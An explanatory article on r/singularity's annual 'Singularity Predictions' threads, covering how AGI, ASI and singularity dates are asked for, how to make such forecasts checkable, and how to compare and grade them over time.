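# kevinmise's annual "Singularity Predictions" threads on r/singularity

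## What the threads ask and how the series recurs

"Singularity Predictions" is a yearly series of threads on r/singularity, a Reddit forum about the technological singularity. Around each New Year, the user kevinmise opens a new thread and asks readers to predict the years in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the singularity will arrive. People answer in the comments and give their reasons. Each new thread links to earlier ones, so people can look up their old forecasts.

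### The forum

r/singularity dates from 28 January 2008, the same day as its smaller neighbour r/AGI, according to Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, a study of how Reddit users talk about trusting AI. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, described it as a technology-focused forum for AI, the future of humanity and "speculative questions about technological and existential transformation". They studied it alongside r/Buddhism, r/Christianity and r/spirituality, among others, which is odd company for a technology forum but fits one where people ask what will become of the human race.

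r/MachineLearning, a practitioners' forum with roughly 3.1 million members, also directs AGI discussion to r/singularity, and sends beginners and career questions to other forums, according to *About r/MachineLearning* on The Hive Index, a directory of online communities. Questions about AGI dates therefore tend to be answered by enthusiasts.

r/singularity had roughly 4.0 million members in late 2026, according to the Hive Index's *About r/singularity*. Nearly all of that growth is recent. The forum gained 42,000 members in 2021, 1.6 million in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024 and 342,000 in 2025. The directory has no figure for 2022, but its yearly gains from 2013 through 2021 total only about 129,000. The forum was therefore a small fraction of its current size when any edition from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was posted. Membership is also a poor guide to participation, since most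 members of a large forum never comment on a given thread.

### Three years and a reason

In the New Year post that opens each thread, kevinmise asks participants to predict the year AGI will arrive. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The technology journalist Kevin Roose used a similar definition in a forecast included in *2025 in AI predictions*, a round-up of public predictions: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead defines AGI as systems that do most of the work people are paid for, in many different fields, at least as well as people. Expert surveys often use a stricter definition, machines that outperform humans at every task. AI could do most tasks years before it can do every task, so a year given without a definition leaves some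 doubt about what the forecaster had in mind.

ASI is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) defines it as far more capable than even the smartest human in every domain, and outlines how AGI could lead to it. Once an AGI can do scientific research as well as any human, its developers can run many copies of it and split the work of designing a more powerful successor among them.

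The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological growth accelerates beyond human control or prediction. The best-known version goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine improves itself, the improved machine is better at making improvements, and each generation arrives faster than the last. The main reason to ask about the singularity separately from AGI and ASI is that it describes what happens to the world, while they describe what a machine can do.

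The time from AGI to ASI depends on how well the copying route works. If research speeds up roughly in line with the number of copies, the gap could be short. A forecaster might still expect a long gap because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or because developers might hold back. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists properties that an AGI would need before anyone could safely deploy it: people can specify a task for it without misunderstanding, it complies at once when they correct it, and they can shut it down at any time. It describes building an AGI with even one of these properties as very difficult. Requiring all of them before using an AGI to develop its successor could therefore delay ASI for some time.

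The step from ASI to the singularity depends on progress in the physical world. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using evidence and reasoning to do good, asked for a year of AGI and a year of singularity. It offered several definitions of the singularity, including a point beyond which nobody can predict and explosive economic growth. One respondent, who gave 2040 for the singularity, commented that explosive economic growth might come with AGI or even before it, and so chose a more demanding test, that physical resources double every year or less. The respondent thought this would take years after AGI because someone would first have to solve robotics or molecular manufacturing.

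The comment also shows that the order of the three events can vary. This respondent could have put the singularity at or before AGI under the economic reading, but under the physical reading it came well after. Someone who accepts Good's picture and expects the loop to take months might reasonably give the same year for all three.

Expert surveys show a similar split between what machines can do and how the world uses them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts' AGI forecasts have moved over five years from mid-century toward the near term. Full automation of labour requires employers to deploy the technology as well as laboratories to build it. In one of the surveys the paper covers, the estimate for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still in the next century.

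Asking for three dates therefore also reveals the two gaps between them, which can be more interesting than the dates themselves. For example, one person might predict AGI in 2030, ASI in 2031 and the singularity in 2045, while another predicts 2030, 2040 and 2041. In a poll about AGI alone, they would appear to agree. But the first expects AI to improve itself quickly and then be slowed by factories, supply chains and the speed of construction, while the second expects research beyond the human level to go slowly, but the world to change quickly once it succeeds.

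Separate questions also stop people from confusing predictions that give the same years for different events. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Roose expects at least one company to *claim* AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, while the commentator David Shapiro gives "2026 or 2027" for ASI.

kevinmise's choice of milestones is not the only possible one. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* has no ASI question. In its place is a year in which things turn "crazy", which respondents could define for themselves; the suggestions included unemployment above 20% in most countries, economic growth above 10% a year and a widespread loss of confidence in what is true. Such signs are easier for an ordinary person to notice than a machine's superiority in every domain. But they bundle technology with politics and economics, and a recession or a war could produce some of them without any help from AI. An ASI question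 stays closer to the machine, at the price of being harder to settle.

After asking for predicted years, kevinmise asks respondents for their reasons. The 2040 answer shows why these are useful. Without its reason, it could be read as a forecast about software or the economy. With the reason, readers can see that it depends on robotics and manufacturing, and the respondent knows what news should change it. A sudden advance in factory robots would justify an earlier year, but another chatbot release probably would not.

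### The links between editions

The links to earlier editions connect the separate polls into a series. They matter more on r/singularity than they would on a quiet forum. Pessianzadeh and colleagues retrieved 77,729 posts from the subreddit dated between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025, or about 2,500 a month. At that rate, the subreddit gets about 30,000 posts a year, so few readers would find last year's thread by scrolling.

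A returning user can follow a link to an old edition, find their earlier answer and post a new one in the current thread, explaining, for example, why they still expect AGI in the same year but ASI three years sooner. This is better than editing the original comment because both answers stay public. Comments are easy to edit on a forum. During *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, for instance, one participant took up a suggestion and edited a post and several comments to add a missing year. Those edits made the text clearer, but editing a forecast in the same way can leave later readers unable to see what it used to be.

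It also leaves forecasters to review their own predictions. In a round-up such as *2025 in AI predictions*, a compiler decides whose old statements to revisit, whereas on r/singularity anyone who answered can revisit their own, including people no compiler would think to quote. Doing so is voluntary, and a user who was badly wrong has an obvious reason not to return to the old thread.

An old edition may be missing some forecasts even if its link still works, because users can delete their Reddit content and moderators can remove it. Pessianzadeh and colleagues' data excludes posts marked as deleted or removed.

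No independent source establishes when the series began, which years had an edition, or whether kevinmise has changed the questions. The last of these matters most to anyone who follows the links, because different answers in two editions of "Singularity Predictions" could reflect new wording rather than a change of mind, so a reader should compare the prompts first. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* matches two of its three questions to a 2023 survey on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, because answers to differently worded questions are hard to compare.

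## How to give a year that can be checked later

A link to an old answer is of little use if nobody can tell whether it came true. kevinmise's prompt lets people decide what their years refer to, so it is up to each writer to make their answer checkable, which takes a few extra sentences.

Suppose a user writes only "AGI 2029" but believes there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2029 and an 80% chance by the end of 2036. None of these probabilities are in the comment, and a reader in 2030 would not know what to look for.

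### Define the event

The user should first write down what would have to happen for AGI to count as having arrived. This is a resolution criterion, a test stated in advance for whether a prediction came true.

Experienced forecasters also sometimes fail to say what would count as a correct prediction. The investor Nathan Benaich closes the yearly State of AI Report with predictions and grades them the following year. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine from the 2026 edition, and the last is only "AGI 2027," with no definition or test. The other eight describe more specific events, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule for purchases made by AI agents. Lee's Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?", 2026) also says that AGI is the only one without a definition.

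Even the deadline can be disputed. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents its list as predictions for "the next 12 months", which end in October 2027. An AGI that appeared in December 2027 would arrive in the right year but after the deadline.

One vague word can make a prediction hard to score. In 2025 Benaich's team predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" on their own, from hypothesis to paper. Three AI projects reported discoveries over the following year, but the State of AI Report counted the prediction as only a partial success because people did not broadly agree on how significant the discoveries were.

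The choice of event can also move a date by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

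The same panel also forecast when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The medians were 2030 and 2028. The panel answered both questions in the same weeks, so newer information or a different set of respondents cannot explain a gap of about twenty years. Few forecasters would call the software milestone AGI, but someone who thinks of AGI as "an AI that can do a day's work by itself" means something close to it, and could write "AGI 2030" without disagreeing with the panel.

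The institute also made the panel the judge, asking panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. A vote can settle disputes that a written definition leaves open, but the date then depends partly on how quickly panelists are persuaded.

Borrowing a published definition saves effort, but the forecaster should copy all of it. A footnote to the institute's post summarises the event as AI beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, and it leaves out the cost limit. A criterion with several conditions should also state that all of them must hold. According to Lee, Benaich's team follows this rule in its own grading and gives no credit for meeting only the easiest condition.

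### Say what the year means

In the example, 2029 is the median year, meaning the user thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2029 as after it. This is a much weaker claim than "AGI will probably arrive in 2029". The user's probability rises by 30 percentage points over two years, from 20% at the end of 2027 to 50% at the end of 2029. If it rises by the same amount each year, the user gives AGI only a 15% chance of arriving in 2029 itself.

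"By 2029" is also ambiguous, since it can mean before the year starts or before it ends. With the same equal split, the user's probability is 35% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the end.

Other people give the year they consider most likely, which can be far from their median. In 2020, Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace used *Forecasting Thread* to ask people to spread probabilities for the arrival of human-level AGI over many years. Ngo's *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* combined the 14 forecasts that LessWrong users shared. The combined forecast had a median date of 20 June 2047, but its most likely date was 2 November 2033. The curve peaked early and had a long tail of later dates, which put the median more than 13 years after the peak.

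A single year can also leave out the chance that AGI never comes. The experts' 2050 assumes that the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). An even chance overall requires a 62.5% chance under that assumption (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the even-chance date falls in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it moves the date by several years. Anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive should say whether their year allows for that.

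### Give a range

Two users can give the same median year but spread their probability differently around it. A second invented user might also write "AGI 2029" but believe there is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 90% chance by the end of 2030. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, this user was badly wrong, while the original user, who left half of the probability for the years after 2029, has little reason to be surprised.

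The original user's range, 2027 to 2036, holds the middle 60% of the probability. That leaves a 40% chance that AGI falls outside it, so an arrival in 2040 would not by itself show that the forecast was bad. The range extends two years before the median and seven after. The expert panel's range is also lopsided, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. This shape makes sense because there is a limit to how soon AGI can arrive, but it could be delayed for a very long time. A forecast of "2029, give or take three years" would not show that a long delay is possible.

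Some people cannot honestly name a median year but can still make a forecast that can be checked. One respondent to *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum poll, tried a random number generator, got 2158 and then 2083, and had no idea which was the better answer. The same person was confident that AGI had much less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of arriving by 2035, which is a very bold forecast.

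### Give reasons and say what would change the date

Forecasters who give a reason help readers see which news matters, as with the poll respondent who tied a 2040 singularity to robotics. Naming a result and a deadline is better still. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Someone who had written "about three and a half hours by December" would have known within weeks that progress was running ahead of their forecast.

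Near-term predictions like this let people check a long forecast early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they had worked hard to make the predictions in their AI 2027 scenario concrete and falsifiable, which allowed them to grade the first year's predictions in early 2026.

### The example rewritten

With these additions, the invented user's "AGI 2029" might become:

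> I give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029, and 80% by the end of 2036. The other 20% is for later or never. I'll count it as AGI when a published test, run by someone other than the company selling the system, shows that a single AI system on general sale can do at least 90% of the tasks in each of five desk jobs (accountant, paralegal, programmer, translator, insurance underwriter) as well as an experienced professional. The date that counts is when the system went on sale. I chose these years because AI keeps managing longer programming tasks, and I think the other desk jobs will follow. The slowest will be the ones where a mistake takes months to show up. If no system has passed for at least two of the jobs by the end of 2027, I'll move my 50% year to 2032 or later. If one has passed for four by then, I'll move it to 2028.

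Other users could object that five desk jobs are too few, or that AGI should include physical work, but they would know what they were disagreeing with. The test's weakness is that somebody has to run it, so the user could add a fallback in case nobody does, such as a majority vote by a named panel of experts.

### A poll that asks for medians

*Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, included an AGI question about the year by which AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". For this and for the questions about the singularity and a "crazy" world, the poll asked people to give the median year of their distribution, with "an even chance of happening before or after". That makes clear what the year means, but the AGI question is still loose because it does not state how many of those tasks AI must be able to do, or how well.

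Respondents chose from 21 options: every year from 2026 to 2030, increasingly wide steps up to 2300, "later" and "never". The median answers were 2035 for AGI, 2038.5 for the singularity and 2035 for a "crazy" world. Nobody could choose 2038.5, the midpoint between the neighbouring options 2037 and 2040. The organiser estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale, and compared the results with LessWrong medians of 2030 for AGI and 2040 for the singularity.

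Using the 2034 estimate, the overall medians had the world becoming "crazy" about one year after AGI, but when the organiser matched each person's answers, the gap was about three years. The organiser personally expected "crazy" to come six years before AGI, partly because of economic modelling that showed annual global growth reaching 10% before 2029.

Several respondents complained about the format. The software displayed one person's answer of 2029 as "70% 2026". Another reader had to count positions along the scale to work out what it meant, and suggested that people begin their comments with a full sentence, such as "50% chance the Year of Crazy happens by 2029". One participant didn't name the event in a comment, so the organiser had to ask which one it was about. Someone else asked whether "crazy" included causes unrelated to AI. The organiser was inclined to count only changes significantly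 associated with AI, but had not put that in the question.

The poll also didn't let users give a range, so both of the invented "AGI 2029" users would have picked the same position and appeared to agree.

### The case for a loose prompt

The longest argument in the comments on the poll came from the person with the random number generator. It cited the lack of an agreed theory of intelligence and four prominent researchers (Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins), each confident in a completely different route to AGI. None of this could appear in a median, but kevinmise's open prompt has room for it and is also easy to answer with only a year and a sentence.

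Ngo concluded from the 2020 thread that "Vaguely defining the question worked surprisingly well". Participants chose their own interpretations. Tim Dettmers required an AGI to make no "silly" mistakes, and his forecast was substantially different as a result. Another user took criteria from the forecasting site Metaculus, including a demanding version of the Turing test. Rohin Shah forecast transformative AI instead of AGI. Their answers showed that they disagreed about what AGI is, which a precise question would have hidden.

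One commenter objected that the numbers were not meaningful because "AGI" could mean anything from a collection of AI services able to replace most menial jobs, with a success rate above 50%, to a single system that can do everything any human can at no marginal cost. This is a good objection to the combined median, which Ngo said she was sharing mostly out of curiosity, but a weaker one to individual forecasts, at least where people explained what they meant by AGI.

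The 2020 thread left the definition loose, but participants had to divide their probability between intervals of years, using a tool called Elicit, and most tied those intervals to specific assumptions. Ngo thought this helped to change people's minds. For example, readers could see and dispute Ben Pace's 30% chance that the world would reach a stable state in which nobody builds AGI before 2100. Forecasting this way also took more work than typing a year, which may be one reason only 14 people shared forecasts. kevinmise leaves both the definition and the probabilities open, so users who want their answers to be checkable have to supply both.

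## How to compare answers across people and years

A reader can follow one person's answers over several years or summarise everyone's answers in each year. These tasks need different methods because the first follows the same forecaster throughout, while the second covers groups that may have few participants in common.

### Follow one person

Suppose a user predicts AGI for 2030 in the 2024 thread and for 2031 in the 2025 thread. AGI is six years away both times, whereas it would have been five years away in 2025 if the user had kept the 2030 date. Anyone following a user should therefore record both the predicted year and the years remaining, counted from the date of the comment, since answers posted on 30 December and 2 January fall in different calendar years but are only three days apart.

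A user can predict that AGI is the same number of years away in every thread and still be consistent. Someone who gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving in any given year has a median about six years away, and it will still be six years away next year if AGI has not arrived. Only a long run of years without AGI can show that this forecast is wrong. At 11% a year, there is only a 10% chance of going 20 years without AGI, so the user ought to start lowering the 11% well before then.

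The median can even move further away when the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived. The invented "AGI 2029" user gave a 20% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2036. Suppose they wrote this at New Year 2027 and a year passes without AGI. That rules out the first 20%, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave 60%, which is the 20% ruled out plus half of the remaining 80%. If the probability rises evenly between the stated years, that date is in spring 2032. The median was 3 years away and is now about 4.3 years away.

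A later date is not by itself a sign of bad forecasting, and the reasons for the change matter more. In a reasonable update, the user names something that happened, such as stalled progress on a benchmark, and moves the date by an amount that fits. It looks more like a receding date if the user gives the same reasons each year, always predicts a date the same number of years away, and ignores missed milestones that they had named themselves.

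Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has an unusually full public record of forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI dates he gave from 2018 to January 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. The table treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the project does.

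| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 |

For two years the predicted date stayed the same, so the time remaining shrank. Then the median slipped by more than three years in twelve months, and a reader in January 2026 could have suspected that the date would keep receding. But the April update moved it earlier after coding progress was faster than the group had expected, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again.

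The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. An acceleration this large was very unlikely under their earlier model, so a big update was reasonable, though the new date could still be wrong.

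Even this record has flaws. The 2018 entry, 2070, is a guess based on Kokotajlo's 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040. The November 2020 entry, 2030, comes from a statement about a "point of no return", so part of the apparent 20-year drop from early 2020 could come from forecasting a different event. Newspapers also mistakenly reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast. According to the group, several compared 2027, which had been its most likely year, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out.

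### Summarise everyone

The median prediction can change between years even if nobody changes their mind, because new people answer. For example, if three users answer 2030, 2040 and 2050, the median is 2040. If all three repeat their answers the next year and four newcomers say 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031, the median falls to 2030.

The newcomers can also hide a real change. If each of the original three had moved their prediction five years later, to 2035, 2045 and 2055, the new median would be 2031. Someone comparing only the medians would conclude that expectations had moved nine years earlier, even though every returning user's prediction had moved later. Departures also affect the median, which would drop from 2040 to 2035 if the user who said 2050 left and nobody joined.

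The remedy is to match usernames and report returning users and newcomers separately, with the size of each group. In the original example, the returning users' median is 2040 in both years and the newcomers' is 2029.5. The returning users' answers show whether they changed their minds, although people who come back every year may be unusual. The overall median still describes that year's thread, but it can't show a change of opinion.

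Before calculating anything, the reader has to turn loosely worded comments into dates. "Never" can be ranked after every year when finding a median, but it can't be included in an average. "By 2040" is harder to convert because the user may expect AGI much sooner. It is safer to record 2040 as the latest date than to guess the user's median. It is also safer to check whether the result changes when such answers are left out.

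### An early dataset and its correction

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) faced these problems in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which drew on a collection of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the middle of a range or the year with a stated 50% chance. If someone had predicted only superintelligence or a partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

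Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how far ahead each person had predicted AI would arrive. Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive, and many people took away the joke that AI is always 20 years off. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found little support for it.

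Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a *prediction* relied on expert authority, so Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others were counted as experts on one occasion and non-experts on another. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data was public.

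When Armstrong sorted the people by field, he found that 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people outside AI and futurism. The data was sparse, but treating all experts as one group had hidden a large disagreement between kinds of expert.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* page describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions. It excludes duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Anyone compiling kevinmise's threads would need similar rules to avoid counting a user who posts three times as three people.

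In the cleaned data, predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. These predictions came mostly from different people, and most were made within 20 years of one another, so the apparent shift to later dates doesn't show that any one person kept postponing their predicted date.

### Who answers, and what they see first

People choose whether to answer a Reddit thread, so the results will have self-selection bias if those who answer differ from those who don't. People who expect the singularity soon, for example, may be more likely to join a forum about it, open a prediction thread and post a date.

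People with exciting predictions may be keener to publish them. AI Impacts looked for this effect by comparing voluntary public statements with surveys of similar groups. The surveys gave dates about a decade later, which fits the idea, but the comparison was rough. The gaps ranged from a survey date two years earlier than the statements to one 23 years later.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a more recent survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described earlier, gave 2050 for a test that covered only non-physical work. The choice of people probably explains this gap. The wording can't explain it, because the group with the harder test gave the earlier date.

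Participants in a thread can also read one another's answers before they post. If the first ten comments give 2029, someone who was thinking of 2040 might settle on 2033, and fifty answers would then not be fully independent judgements. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which he attributed at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have been conforming, or he may have heard good arguments. When a participant in a thread gives a new reason along with a date, that is some evidence that arguments changed their mind.

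Voting may also bias the comparison. A reader who sorts by popularity and stops after twenty comments sees the ones other Reddit users voted up, perhaps for a joke, a careful argument or a date they were hoping for. Sorting by time and reading every answer avoids this problem, although it can't undo the effect that popular comments had on people who posted later. Votes should not be counted as extra forecasts. The size of these biases in kevinmise's threads is unknown.

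### Check old forecasts

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For the first review, Brooks (2019) left the original post unchanged, including its typos, and copied its tables into a new post with a column for updates. He marks accurate dates in green, overly pessimistic dates in red and overly optimistic dates in blue. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

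Keeping a prediction's original wording lets readers dispute its grade. Many of Brooks's dates mean "no earlier than", so those predictions are correct even if the event never happens. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but expects to mark them as "not wrong" when those dates arrive.

In the same post, Brooks graded seven predictions before their deadlines. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He had meant cars with no human help, but he now also counts services whose remote staff can step in, which makes the prediction more likely to fail. But grading it in July 2026 depends on a second forecast, that Waymo cannot expand fast enough in 2027.

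Copying can introduce changes even in a record this careful. For the first limited driverless taxi service in a major US city, the 2019 table has "no earlier than 2022", while the July 2026 table has 2021. A user reviewing an old r/singularity answer should paste in the original wording and link to it.

Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, graded other people's predictions in *2025 in AI predictions*. Most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%. Another expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor called the list a "convenience sample" and warned that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

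Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded nearly the opposite in October. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

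The samples account for part of the difference. Taylor chose notable public statements, while much of Todd's evidence came from a panel whose members all answered the same questions. The two reviews largely agree on company leaders, who appear in both. Taylor marked predictions by Elon Musk and Dario Amodei as mostly false or false, and Todd found that leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's review also covers most of 2026, when AI improved very quickly. But the period can't be the whole explanation, since AI had already beaten some of Todd's forecasts by the end of 2025. The survey that Epoch AI analysed covered the same year as Taylor's list. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right, but respondents expected leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

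The form of the question also affects which errors can show up. A prediction that "AI will do this by December" can be wrong only by being too optimistic, because it still counts as correct if AI does it in February of that year. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. A forecast of a test score can be too high or too low, so it can show underestimates that a list of deadlines would hide.

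Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would, in 2025, solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous math problems with a million-dollar reward. Taylor marked this false. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, McLau's deadline was about nine months early and the survey's median date was about 28 years late, but only McLau's prediction could have been marked wrong at the end of 2025.

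Lifland and Kokotajlo avoided this by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in AI 2027. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, something the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months. An r/singularity user could make the same comparison with any milestones they had predicted dates for.

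A score is also hard to judge without a baseline. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. A user who correctly predicts five times that AGI won't arrive next year has done no better than the first rule.

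Accurate forecasts for one year may not be much evidence that someone's prediction for a distant date is right. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in forecasting 2025 as people who expected it later.
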